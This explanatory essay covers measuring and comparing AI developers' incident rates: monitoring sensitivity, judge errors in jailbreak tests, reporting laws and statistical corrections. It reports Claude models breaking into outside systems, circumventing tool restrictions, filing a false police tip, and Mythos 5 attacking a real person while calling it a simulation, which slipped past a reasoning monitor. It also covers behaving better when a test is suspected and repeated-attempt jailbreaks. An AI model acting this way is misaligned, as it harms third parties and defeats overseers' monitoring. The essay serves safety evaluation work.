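The rate a developer publishes depends on the unit it counts. *Reckless Agentic Behavior*, a summary of part of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that Anthropic's monitoring found the model circumventing restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of completions. A completion is a single response, and an agent may produce hundreds during one task. At 200 completions per task, a rate of 0.01% could mean up to 2% of tasks involved a circumvention. The figure also includes only behaviour that the monitor recognised.

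### What Anthropic found as its search widened

Anthropic's search went through several stages in 2026, and each had a different scope:

| Stage | Records covered | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| July | About 141,000 transcripts of hacking tests | Three incidents |
| August | A set of transcripts that the July search had missed | A fourth incident, from January |
| After the fourth incident | About 481 million transcripts of many kinds | The same four, and none as severe |
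| Published in October | Runs in which Claude could have reached the internet | Less severe cases, number not given |

The July search used AI agents to find the relevant transcripts, but it missed a set in which the model also had internet access. Anthropic found these transcripts while assembling records for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. They included a case in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems. This changed the date of the earliest known incident from April to January and increased the longest known delay before discovery from about three months to about seven. The more thorough search made Anthropic's detection appear slower.

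For the larger search, Anthropic first scanned 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public web addresses. The scan flagged 9.2 million, about 2%, which Claude then reviewed. The search is fairly good evidence that intrusions as serious as the first four were rare in these records, although it depends on a Claude model recognising misconduct by other Claude models.

The wider search also makes any rate hard to interpret. Three incidents in 141,000 transcripts is 2.1 per 100,000, while four in 481 million is about 2,500 times lower. The larger set included training environments and the logs of subordinate agents, many of which probably offered little opportunity to break into anything. Anthropic could truthfully quote either rate, but neither measures the risk in ordinary use.

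In a test by the UK AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions that affected real people and organisations in 9 of 43 runs (21%), according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The three incidents from July involved six of 141,000 runs (0.004%). This 5,000-fold difference reflects how carefully each organisation looked, but also differences in what they tested and counted. The institute had deliberately turned on internet access, and it counted unsanctioned actions in general, not just intrusions. It also tested only one model, which later turned out to be the most willing to misbehave of those Anthropic tried in simulations.

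### The October report and the Philadelphia police tip

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes four kinds of less serious behaviour. Claude models exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, worked around restrictions to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade limits on a tool. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic said the cases it found had minimal real-world impact.

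Most of these cases came from the review that began in July. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*, explains that Anthropic first looked for incidents as severe as the earlier intrusions, found no more, and then searched for less severe ones. Anthropic was still scanning a much larger pool of lower-risk transcripts, its internal use of Claude and its training environments. Rijo notes that Anthropic left out how many incidents it had found, how many transcripts it had read and what fraction of runs had gone wrong.

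This order of searching changes the share of known incidents that are serious. After the first stages, all four known incidents were serious. If the October review had found 20 minor cases, that share would have dropped to 17% without any change in the models.

The case that attracted the most attention began at 11:27 p.m. on 18 July. Anthropic had asked Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. The model reached a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders and submitted a message saying it might have seen someone matching the description, although the site contained no description. Its instructions forbade logging in, entering personal data and submitting anything destructive, but did not forbid submitting forms.

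Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic* (2026), citing TechCrunch and the BBC, reports that Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September and told the police on 7 October. Anthropic's own report gives 8 October. The police called "the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident" unacceptable. Using the earlier date, the delay was longer than that:

| Interval | Days |
| --- | --- |
| Submission to discovery | 72 |
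| Discovery to notification | 9 |
| Submission to notification | 81 |

Almost 90% of the delay came before discovery. A metric that started when Anthropic found the tip would count only nine days, which might seem fairly prompt. The police are right that the full period matters to them, since a false lead could have wasted investigators' time throughout.

Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police did not know about the incident until Anthropic told them, and then found the false tip in their records, marked as spam. If Anthropic had not widened its search, the incident would probably have remained unknown. Anthropic would also have avoided the criticism, so public anger at late discovery can discourage the searches that uncover such incidents.

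### What a rival's silence shows

A developer may report no failures because its systems have not failed, because it has not found the failures, or because it has found them and decided not to publish them. The absence of reports is evidence of safety only to the extent that the developer would probably have found and published a failure if one had occurred.

Let p be the probability, before anyone looks at the public record, that a developer's model has had a certain kind of incident. Let d be the chance that the developer detects the incident, and r the chance that it then reports it. If the developer says nothing:

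P(incident | silence) = p(1 − dr) / [p(1 − dr) + (1 − p)]

The table shows the result for two values of p. The higher value might suit a developer known to have used the same faulty test environment as its rivals.

| Chance of detection | Chance of reporting if detected | Probability of an incident after silence, starting from 50% | Starting from 80% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 90% | 16% | 43% |
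| 90% | 30% | 42% | 74% |
| 20% | 90% | 45% | 77% |
| 20% | 30% | 48% | 79% |

Silence from a developer that searches well and publishes reliably is quite reassuring. In the other three rows, silence changes the estimate by no more than eight percentage points. Before September, Google's silence about the Irregular tests deserved little weight, even from someone who trusted its monitoring, because nobody outside the company knew whether it would publish such an incident.

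Disclosure can unfairly hurt a developer's reputation. Anthropic's report is certain evidence that its models misbehaved, while a competitor that discloses nothing still gets the benefit of the doubt. Readers who assume that no reports means no incidents will tend to rank the most open developer last.

### Whether the monitoring would notice

In its review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, on Claude Opus 4.6, METR (2026) was reassured in part because the model's first weeks of public use had passed without a major incident. An early version of that model had already broken into outside systems in January, but nobody discovered this until August. The intrusion happened in a test, so it does not contradict METR's statement about public use, but it shows that an absence of known incidents is weak evidence when no one has searched all the records.

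METR was more critical in its October 2026 *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Its best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment low as of July. But it based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, not on Anthropic's safeguards or training, and it was not confident that Anthropic's methods would have revealed a higher risk if there had been one. METR had also seen examples, left out of the public version by Anthropic, that suggested the monitoring was weaker than outsiders would think.

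This is a judgement about detection sensitivity by reviewers with unusual access. A reader comparing public documents would have overestimated Anthropic's monitoring. The same could be true of other developers, perhaps to a greater extent, since a critical review of one company doesn't show how its competitors would do under similar scrutiny.

Anthropic tested whether its monitors would have caught the three incidents from July, and the results give a more specific reason for concern. New monitors that block actions as they happen caught the behaviour reliably, and the classifiers that accompany its coding products would have stopped two of the three. Another monitor, which reads a model's written reasoning afterwards, caught two but missed the Claude Mythos 5 case. The model had repeatedly stated that it was in a simulation, which led the monitor to classify the incident as causing no real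 harm.

Anthropic considers the missed incident the most worrying of the three. A weak search normally makes the share of incidents that are serious look too high, but it could make that share look too low if the most dangerous failures involve reasoning that misleads the monitor. Three incidents can't establish how often this happens, but they show that the share won't necessarily be too high.

Human reviewers can also reduce the sensitivity of a monitoring system. Anthropic found that reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings about flawed training environments as false alarms. If a monitor flags 80% of real problems and reviewers wrongly dismiss a quarter of those warnings, the system finds 60% of the problems.

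Monitoring may get harder with each generation of models. In May 2026 the UK AI Security Institute published *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*, which draws on 25 expert interviews to examine how oversight might deteriorate. In December 2026 it reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* that this was already happening. Newer models solve more hard problems without writing out their reasoning and have more control over what their visible reasoning contains. In simulated tests, they were also more likely than older models to get past a monitor that saw only their actions. The institute does not think other methods can yet fully replace reading a model's reasoning.

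Comparing a developer's failure rate with its own past rate can mislead, because the share of failures it detects may have changed. If a new model fails 20% more often per session than its predecessor, but the developer finds only 40% of its failures, down from 60%, the recorded rate will be 1.2 × 40/60 = 0.8 times the old one, an apparent improvement of 20%. A developer may also replace its model and its monitors in the same month, so a change in the recorded rate could come from either. A trend is informative only if the developer has measured how well it detects failures in both models.

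### Amazon and the surge in child-protection reports

The National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC), the US clearinghouse for reports of online child abuse, recorded about 67,000 AI-related reports in 2024 and more than a million in 2025. This increase does not by itself show that criminals had started using AI on a much larger scale.

Bloomberg reported in January 2026 that the vast majority of the 2025 reports came from Amazon, which had found suspected abuse material while scanning data it had collected to train AI models. These reports concerned material already in circulation, not material people had produced with Amazon's AI. NCMEC said it could do little with them because Amazon had not supplied details of where the material came from.

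If Amazon sent 90% of a million reports, everyone else sent about 100,000. That is one and a half times the 2024 total, while the full million is fifteen times that total. Misuse of AI for this purpose may well have grown substantially, but the million reports mostly reflect one company scanning a very large dataset and reporting the results. A company that trained on similar data without scanning it would have reported nothing.

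US federal law requires online service providers to report apparent child abuse material that they become aware of, but it does not require them to search for it. The companies that search hardest are therefore likely to report the most material, and the laws on AI incidents have a similar weakness.

### What the law requires developers to report

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, was the first US state law to require developers of the most powerful models to report certain incidents. New York's RAISE Act was signed in December 2025 and is due to take effect in January 2027. As amended, it closely follows SB 53. The EU AI Act applies to general-purpose models that it classes as posing systemic risk.

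| Law | Incidents a developer must report | Deadline |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SB 53 | Death or injury caused by loss of control of a model, or by theft of or tampering with its weights; harm from a catastrophic risk; some cases of a model deceiving its developer | 15 days after discovery, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| RAISE Act | Similar to SB 53 | 72 hours |
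| EU AI Act | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of fundamental-rights law; serious harm to property or the environment | Without undue delay; a voluntary code of practice specifies 2 to 15 days |

These thresholds are high. Under SB 53, a risk is catastrophic if it could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. Deception counts only if the model uses it to subvert the developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, and in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

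The Philadelphia tip falls well below all of these reporting thresholds. The intrusions during hacking tests would also be hard to fit into California's categories, because there is no sign that they injured anyone or came close to causing a catastrophe. They are closer to being reportable in Europe, where the code of practice sets a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches. Lawyers could argue about whether an intrusion by a model under test is serious enough and whether the duty applies before the model is on the market.

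If developers had to report every circumvented restriction, regulators could receive thousands of trivial cases and miss the important ones, and developers would have another reason to look for failures less. High reporting thresholds help avoid these problems, but they also mean that most of the failures that could be used to calculate a rate become public only if the developer chooses to publish them.

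The deadlines also start when the developer learns of an incident. If SB 53 had applied to the police tip, Anthropic would have met the 15-day limit, because it told the police nine days after discovering the event, though 81 days after it happened. A developer that never discovered the event would have had nothing to report. The EU Act goes somewhat further by requiring developers to track serious incidents as well as report them, but it does not set a minimum share of records to check.

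These duties also may not produce figures that outsiders can compare. California exempts incident reports from public-records requests. From 2027, its Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual summary that anonymises and combines the information, so readers will not be able to tell which developer reported what.

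## Common tests and the errors of the judges that score them

An outsider who can't see developers' incident records can instead give every system the same test. Each system then has the same exposure, and the tester rather than the developer decides what to publish. But a person, a simple rule or another AI model still has to judge which outputs count as failures. A judge that overlooks failures lowers the test's failure count, just as weak monitoring lowers an incident count.

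Many safety tests report an **attack success rate**, the share of adversarial prompts that the judge scored as eliciting unwanted behaviour from the system. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that comparisons of these rates often do not support the conclusions people draw from them. They say a meaningful comparison requires both **conceptual coherence**, which means that the two rates estimate quantities worth comparing, and **measurement validity**, which means that each rate measures its quantity accurately.

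A hypothetical clinical trial illustrates conceptual coherence. If researchers compared two-year survival under a new treatment with three-year survival under the standard one, a higher figure for the new treatment would not show that it was better, however many patients took part. Lead-time bias creates a similar but less visible mismatch in five-year survival rates, because earlier diagnosis starts the five years sooner.

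### One attempt or 392

Chouldechova and colleagues found such a mismatch in a 2023 comparison of two jailbreaks, which are methods of getting a model to comply with harmful requests. Yangsibo Huang and colleagues had reported that their own method succeeded on 89% of requests to Meta's Llama 2 13B Chat, compared with 31% for an older method. For the older method, Huang's team refined each prompt over 500 steps and then generated a single response. For their own, they generated 392 responses to each request and gave the judge only the one that a scoring model picked as most promising.

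An attack that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of working at least once in 392 attempts (1 − 0.99³⁹² = 0.98). The gap between 89% and 31% is therefore poor evidence that the newer method is more effective.

Chouldechova and colleagues then ran an experiment on two Llama 2 models, generating 49 responses to each request at each of 49 settings. The chance that a single response succeeded stayed at around 20%, except at the settings that made the output most random. But the share of requests with at least one success in 49 attempts rose as the output became more random.

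Both results are possible because an average of 20% can arise in different ways. If 20 requests in 100 always succeed and the rest never do, the rate stays at 20% however often they are repeated. If every request succeeds a fifth of the time, almost all of them will succeed at least once in 49 attempts.

Repeating a request unchanged can work almost as well as a sophisticated jailbreak. When Chouldechova and colleagues sent each of 160 requests to Llama 2 7B Chat 50 times without changing it, 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. An earlier study by Junjie Chu and colleagues used the same requests and reported success rates of 31% for a single attempt and 88% for the best of 17 jailbreaks, which also had about 50 attempts. The studies used different judges, so the comparison is rough, but most of the jailbreak's apparent advantage over a single attempt could come from trying more often.

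Testers can count repeated attempts, since a determined attacker can try many times, but they have to allow every system and every method the same number.

The requests also have to be for something harmful, but some of the 160 were for tips on using adult dating apps or an explanation of how adult websites charge for subscriptions. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that, of the ten requests about political activities, answering one would clearly violate OpenAI's policy, answering seven might violate it, and answering two would be acceptable. A system that answered all ten would have an attack success rate of 100% in this category, although only one answer would clearly violate the policy.

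### How judge errors change a score

A judge can make two kinds of error. Its **sensitivity** is the share of real failures that it flags, which corresponds to detection sensitivity in monitoring. Its **specificity** is the share of acceptable outputs that it correctly passes. Together they determine the rate that a test reports:

observed rate = sensitivity × true rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

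The first term is the failures that the judge catches, and the second is its false alarms. Suppose systems X and Y both fail on 10% of prompts, but Y's failures are subtler. The judge has 90% sensitivity and 98% specificity for X, and 60% and 99% for Y:

- X: 0.90 × 0.10 + 0.02 × 0.90 = 10.8%
- Y: 0.60 × 0.10 + 0.01 × 0.90 = 6.9%

X appears to fail 57% more often than Y, although the two are equally safe and took the same test.

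False alarms matter more when failures are rare, as the most serious ones usually are. The next table keeps the judge's accuracy the same and varies the true rate:

| True failure rate of both systems | Reported for X | Reported for Y |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 46.0% | 30.5% |
| 10% | 10.8% | 6.9% |
| 1% | 2.9% | 1.6% |
| 0.1% | 2.1% | 1.1% |

If X's developer reduced its true failure rate from 1% to 0.1%, the reported rate would fall only from 2.9% to 2.1%. About 96% of the outputs the judge flagged would then be false alarms. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that an imperfect judge overstates low rates and understates high ones. With these figures, the reported rate matches the true rate at 16.7% for X but at 2.4% for Y, so if both had a true rate of 10%, the judge would overstate X's failure rate and understate Y's.

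If the tester knows the judge's accuracy, the formula can be inverted:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

This gives 0.088/0.88 for X and 0.059/0.59 for Y, both 10%. Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect screening test. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) notes that the correction works only if the judge flags real failures more often than it flags acceptable outputs.

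### Why the correction can make a comparison worse

The tester has to measure the judge's accuracy on a sample of outputs that people have labelled. Labelling is expensive, but using one system's sample to correct every system's rate can widen a false gap between them. If the tester measured the judge on X and applied the result to both systems, X's corrected rate would be 10% but Y's would be (0.069 − 0.02)/0.88 = 5.6%. The false gap would grow from 3.9 percentage points to 4.4. If the tester measured the judge on Y instead, X's corrected rate would be 16.6% and the gap would be 6.6 points.

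A shared correction divides the observed gap by sensitivity + specificity − 1. This divisor is less than 1 for any imperfect judge, so the correction enlarges the gap whether or not the gap is real.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows how badly a judge's errors can distort a comparison of real models. It compares how accurately two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered biology questions with known answers, using a third model as the judge. These questions don't test safety, but the same arithmetic applies to safety tests.

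| Method | Gemma's lead over Qwen, in percentage points | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Known answers | +4.8 | |
| Judge's raw scores | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Correction with one shared sample | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Correction with a separate sample for each model | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |

The judge assessed Qwen's answers much more accurately than Gemma's, on which it did little better than chance. Applying the same correction to both models increased Qwen's false lead and gave an interval that excluded the true difference. Using a separate sample for each model removed this false confidence but left an interval too wide to be useful. Another method, which relies more on the human labels when the judge is poor, correctly put Gemma ahead but overstated its lead about threefold.

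Fiedler recommends that evaluators publish the judge's sensitivity and specificity for each model, with uncertainty intervals, and make weaker claims when these rates differ between models. Similar accuracy doesn't guarantee a correct comparison either. On mathematics questions, he found no clear difference in the judge's accuracy on the two models, but the shared correction still turned a true lead of 0.3 points into a deficit of 8.9.

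Measuring the judge separately for each system takes a lot of labelling. If people labelled 100 failures and 100 acceptable outputs from each of X and Y, each corrected rate would have a margin of error of roughly 3 points by Lee and colleagues' variance formula, even if the judge scored an unlimited number of outputs. The margin on the difference would be about 4.5 points, which is larger than the false gap the correction was meant to remove. To collect 100 failures, people would need to read about 1,000 outputs from each system, or 100,000 if the failure rate were 0.1%. Labelling only the outputs the judge flagged would be quicker but would not reveal the failures it missed.

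A judge can also miss whole categories of failure. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examines an AI judge that checked customer-facing transaction agents and recognised only about a fifth of the failure patterns. In the main batch of conversations, the judge reported a failure rate of 0%. No correction can fix this result, because five times zero is still zero, and the judge misses a pattern it doesn't recognise however often it occurs.

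### Evidence that safety judges treat systems differently

Chouldechova and colleagues show that a judge can have similar overall accuracy on two systems and still misstate the difference between them. In their example, each system has a true attack success rate of 50%, and the judge is right about 80% of each system's outputs. But it reports 46% for one system and 60% for the other, because it raises more false alarms about the second system and misses fewer of the successful attacks on it.

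They also cite real cases. Maksym Andriushchenko and colleagues found that Claude 2.1 had a distinctive way of responding safely that both a rule-based judge and a GPT-4 judge often mistook for harmful behaviour. Such false alarms were rare for other models, so Claude 2.1 would have looked less safe than it was. The same researchers' results for two later Claude models depend entirely on the judge:

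| Judge | Attack success rate, Claude Haiku | Attack success rate, Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rule-based | 24% | 40% |
| ChatGPT | 64% | 36% |

At most one of these rankings can be right. Jailbreak studies rarely report how accurate their judge was for each system, so readers usually can't tell whether a published ranking has the same problem. Correcting developers' incident counts would likewise require knowing how accurate each company's monitoring was.

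### Test prompts are not real use

Even a perfect judge measures failures only on the prompts in the test. Suppose one system fails on 1% of ordinary requests and 20% of adversarial ones, while another fails on 2% and 10%. In a test with equal numbers of each, their failure rates are 10.5% and 6%. If only 1% of real requests are adversarial, their failure rates in use are 1.2% and 2.1%, so the system that did worse on the test is safer for customers. Age standardization solves a similar problem for cancer mortality, but outsiders usually don't know the mix of requests a developer's customers send.

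Testers may also remove protections that customers would have. Anthropic notes that the UK AI Security Institute's July 2026 test of Claude Mythos 5 ran without the safeguards against cyber misuse that accompany its general-release models. The unsanctioned actions in that test are strong evidence of what the model would do without those safeguards, but their frequency does not estimate how often customers would encounter such behaviour.

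### Models that recognise a test

Some models behave differently when they think they are being tested. In October 2026 the institute published *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), about the July incident in which Mythos 5 had tried to get malicious code into a real software project. The investigators replayed the situation in simulation, and Mythos 5 continued the attack no matter how much evidence it had that its target was a real person with no part in the exercise. When asked directly, it increasingly acknowledged that an attack would harm a real person. Even when explicitly told not to attack, it continued in 3 of 25 runs.

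Five of the six other models in the main comparison also frequently attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that attacking would cause harm. Models can therefore score much better when asked what would be harmful than when allowed to act.

The institute also gave eight models the same 100 simulated scenarios and counted how often each tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise:

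| Model | Runs with an attempted delivery | What else the institute found |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Raised the possibility of an alignment test in only 2% of runs |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Stated in 89% of runs that the results of its actions were fabricated |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Reached its length limit early in 153 of 200 runs |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Stated in 24% of runs that the results of its actions were fabricated |
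| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Held back mainly because an attack was out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Suspected an alignment test much more often than Mythos 5 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Suspected an alignment test much more often than Mythos 5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Held back mainly because of practical obstacles |

These results come from a common test, but some may be too high and others too low. A model that thinks its target is simulated may attack more readily than it would attack a real one, so GPT-6 Astra's 32% could be too high. A model that suspects its conduct is being tested may behave better than usual, so the rates for the newer Claude models could be too low. GPT-5.5's zero offers limited reassurance, because a more capable model might overcome the obstacles that stopped it.

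Järviniemi and colleagues could not tell how much of the improvement in newer Claude models came from better alignment and how much from recognising the test. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and the institute disagree on this point.

A rough calculation suggests that test recognition is unlikely to explain the whole fall in the attack rate, from 60% for Mythos 5 to 0.3% for Mythos 5.1. If Mythos 5.1 never attacked when it recognised a test and otherwise behaved exactly like Mythos 5, it would have to recognise 99.5% of the tests to produce that fall. In Anthropic's own audits, recognition of a test shaped a substantive choice in 35% of Mythos 5.1's transcripts. But the institute's scenarios may be much easier to recognise than those audits, so this is weak evidence that training also helped.

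The 35% comes from Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, which the LessWrong author cheema discusses in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026). The figure was 32% for Opus 5, 36% for Opus 5.5 and 43% for Mythos 5.2. An AI judge produced these scores too, from evidence about the models' internal states, so they have errors of their own. cheema objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of the size or direction of recognition's effect on Mythos 5.2's behaviour, so readers cannot adjust its test results.

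A model that believes it is in a simulation can behave badly outside tests too. Mythos 5 attacked a real person in July while describing the target as simulated, and OpenAI found this kind of reasoning in 0.76% of its internal deployment traffic. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend treating harmful behaviour in a test as important evidence even when the model has described its environment as simulated.

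## Adjustments that would make comparisons between developers fair

Common tests leave out most of what happens in ordinary use, so a comparison of developers also needs their incident records. Several corrections, most of them from epidemiology, could make those records comparable. The examples below again use developers A and B, whose equally safe systems each had 1,000 failures, 20 of them serious, in 10 million sessions.

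### A shared definition and unit of exposure

The starting point is a simple rate:

incident rate = incidents that meet a shared definition ÷ exposure in a shared unit

The definition is only useful if developers give details of each incident, such as whether anyone was harmed and whether a safeguard blocked the action. If they publish only totals, nobody can exclude the blocked attempts that one developer counts and another doesn't.

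Hospitals already share a unit for bloodstream infections from central lines: infections per 1,000 catheter-days, where a catheter-day is one day with a line in place. An intensive care unit with 6 infections in 3,000 catheter-days has a rate of 2.0. Counting infections per catheter-day works better than counting them per patient because every extra day with a line is another chance of infection. The closest equivalent to a catheter-day may be an hour of work for an AI agent and a conversation for a chatbot.

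One rate for all of a developer's products can still mislead. Suppose two developers' chatbots each fail 50 times per million conversations and their agents 550 times per million tasks. One developer has 9 million conversations and 1 million tasks, and the other has 5 million of each. Their overall rates are 100 and 300 per million, although neither is safer at anything. Applying the same weights to both developers removes the difference:

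standardised rate = sum of (common weight × developer's own rate) over all types of use

With equal weights, both rates are 300. The method fails if uses in the same category carry different risks. An agent that edits a company's live database can do more damage than one that drafts test scripts, but both might count as coding agents.

Developers also need to report for the same periods. Fontela, Quach and colleagues (2012), in *Surveillance Length and Validity of Benchmarks for Central Line-Associated Bloodstream Infection*, simulated what happens when hospitals report for only part of the year. With 480 adult units, three of the year's thirteen four-week periods, chosen at random, were usually enough to get within 10% of the true annual average. With 43 units, it took nine or ten periods, and with four children's units, twelve or thirteen. When the programme fixed the reporting periods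 instead of choosing them at random, the worst errors in the smaller datasets exceeded 2 infections per 1,000 catheter-days, against true rates of only 1.5 to 5.7.

AI developers are only loosely comparable to hospital units, since one developer has far more users than a unit has patients. But there are only about ten leading developers and their serious incidents are rare, so they should probably report year-round.

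### Dividing by detection sensitivity

The next correction estimates how many incidents a developer really had from the number it found:

true count = reported count × share confirmed ÷ sensitivity

The share confirmed is the proportion of reported incidents that prove to be real when someone checks them. For minor failures, A and B might have these figures:

| Measure | A | B |
| --- | --- | --- |
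| Alarms about minor failures | 735 | 140 |
| Share confirmed | 80% | 70% |
| Confirmed minor failures | 588 | 98 |
| Sensitivity | 60% | 10% |
| Estimated true minor failures | 980 | 980 |

Adding the 20 serious failures that each developer noticed gives each developer a total of 1,000 failures, or 100 per million sessions, and the sixfold gap in minor failures disappears.

This is a form of the Rogan–Gladen correction for judge errors, but it uses the share of alarms confirmed instead of the judge's specificity, which is an advantage when failures are rare. With 10 million sessions, an error of 0.01 percentage points in the false-alarm rate would add or remove 1,000 incidents, as many as each developer actually had. Checking 735 alarms by hand is much easier than measuring a false-alarm rate that precisely.

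The correction gives the wrong count if the sensitivity was measured on a different group of incidents. B finds 11.8% of its failures overall but all 20 of its serious ones, so dividing 20 by 0.118 would wrongly give 169 serious failures. Each level of severity therefore needs its own sensitivity, and ideally each type of failure does too.

Sensitivity also has to be measured in the same unit as the count it corrects. *Catching One in Five* calls its corrected figures only an illustration, partly because it measured the share of failure patterns its AI judge recognised, whereas the formula needs the share of individual conversational turns. A monitor that catches a fifth of individual failures will usually catch a fault that recurs ten times, so its sensitivity to faults is much higher than to individual failures.

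A developer's report of zero incidents sets an upper limit on the number that occurred only if the sensitivity of its monitoring, meaning the share of incidents it finds, has been measured. Monitoring that would find three incidents on average has about a 5% chance of finding none. The upper limit is therefore about 3 ÷ sensitivity, which is 5 incidents for a developer that finds 60% of them and 30 for one that finds 10%.

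If a developer publishes only some of the failures it finds, its published count must also be divided by the fraction published. If A published only 98 of its 588 minor failures, dividing 98 by 0.6 would give about 163, and outsiders would have to divide that by one sixth to reach 980. Only someone who can compare A's internal records with its publications can calculate the fraction published.

### Measuring sensitivity with planted cases

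An assessor can measure sensitivity by planting known failures in a developer's records and counting how many the developer finds. With 200 planted cases each, the results for A and B might be:

| Developer | Planted cases found | Sensitivity (95% interval) | Estimated true minor failures |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 120 of 200 | 60% (53–67%) | 980 (about 880–1,110) |
| B | 20 of 200 | 10% (7–15%) | 980 (about 660–1,490) |

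B's estimate is much less precise because dividing by a small number magnifies any error in it. B would need about 2,700 planted cases to match A's relative precision. The true record is therefore also hardest to estimate for a developer that barely looks for problems.

The ranges in the last column allow only for uncertainty in the sensitivity. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) shows how to include other sources of uncertainty. It used GPT-5.4 to judge whether points from different reviewers of a scientific paper were similar, and then simulated 10,000 alternative datasets. Each simulation redrew the judge's measured accuracy and the sample of 82 papers. It redrew whole papers because pairs of points from the same paper are not independent. For AI incidents, the equivalent would be to redraw whole faults, since one fault can cause hundreds of failures.

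Planted cases may be easier to find than real ones, because test writers can only plant failures they have thought of, and the developer may have built its monitors around the same known examples. Real failures can also mislead a monitor in ways that test writers don't anticipate, as Claude Mythos 5's talk of a simulation did. If A's monitoring finds 60% of planted cases but only 30% of real ones, A has 1,960 minor failures, not 980.

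A comparison can still be valid if the planted cases are too easy by the same factor for both developers, because both estimates are then too low but their ratio is right. The factors are less likely to match if one developer knows the planted cases in advance, so an outsider should write them and change them regularly. The planted cases should also pass through human review, because reviewers sometimes dismiss correct alarms.

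Replaying real incidents avoids the artificiality of staged ones, but there are rarely enough of them to estimate a monitor's sensitivity precisely. When Anthropic tested a monitor on its three July intrusions, the monitor caught two, which gives a 95% confidence interval for sensitivity of about 21% to 94%.

Some testing of this kind is already under way. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes an announcement in which OpenAI says that METR recently stress-tested the company's monitors and that the two have preliminarily agreed on another assessment. The results would be most useful for comparing developers if METR ran the same test at other companies.

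### Estimating the total from two searches

Two independent searches of the same records can estimate the number of incidents without any planted cases. Ecologists count animals in the same way. If one search finds 100 incidents, another finds 60, and 30 appear in both, then:

estimated total = 100 × 60 ÷ 30 = 200

The first search found 30 of the second's 60 incidents, which suggests that it found about half of all incidents. It found 100, so the total should be about 200, with a 95% interval of roughly 160 to 240. The two searches found 130 different incidents between them, so about 70 remain undiscovered.

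The formula assumes that an incident found by one search is no more likely than any other to turn up in the second. In practice, both searches tend to find the obvious cases. Suppose there are 100 easy incidents and 100 hard ones:

| Type of incident | True number | Found by first search | Found by second search | Expected in both |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Easy | 100 | 90 | 50 | 45 |
| Hard | 100 | 10 | 10 | 1 |
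| Total | 200 | 100 | 60 | 46 |

The two searches find the same numbers of incidents as before, but 46 incidents now appear in both, so the estimated total is only 130. The estimate now leaves out most of the hard incidents. Two monitors built on similar language models would probably have this problem, so it is better to combine searches that work differently, such as automated review of transcripts and complaints from users.

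The opposite error arises when the second search mainly covers what the first one left out, which makes the overlap too small and the estimate too high. Anthropic's July and August searches can't be combined because the August incident came from transcripts that the July search had missed.

METR's planned work at OpenAI could provide a suitable second search. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date, including failures that the company's own tests and monitors may have missed, and will have access to the monitoring records. If METR finished its search before looking at those records, comparing the two lists would give all three numbers needed for the formula.

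### Dating faults and completing recent months

To remove lead time, developers can report how long each fault lasted:

duration of fault = repair date − estimated start date

Unlike cancer researchers, who have to assume an average lead time, a developer with complete logs can often look up when a fault first caused a failure. If the logs don't go back far enough, it can still report the minimum time the fault lasted. Suppose three faults lasted 5, 12 and 40 days, and two others lasted more than 90. The median is 40 days, even though nobody knows exactly how long the last two lasted. If the developer left those two out, the median would fall to 12 days, so it could improve its figure by deleting logs.

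The start date can also be ambiguous. A model may have a dangerous tendency for months before a user triggers it. Developers could count from the first recorded failure or from the day the model went into use, but they would all have to make the same choice.

Counts for recent months need another correction, because some incidents from those months have not come to light yet:

estimated final count = count so far ÷ share normally reported by this stage

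Suppose a developer normally learns of half its reported incidents within a month, 75% within two months and 90% within three. At the end of November its records might look like this:

| Month of incident | Reported so far | Share normally reported by now | Estimated final count |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| September | 36 | 90% | 40 |
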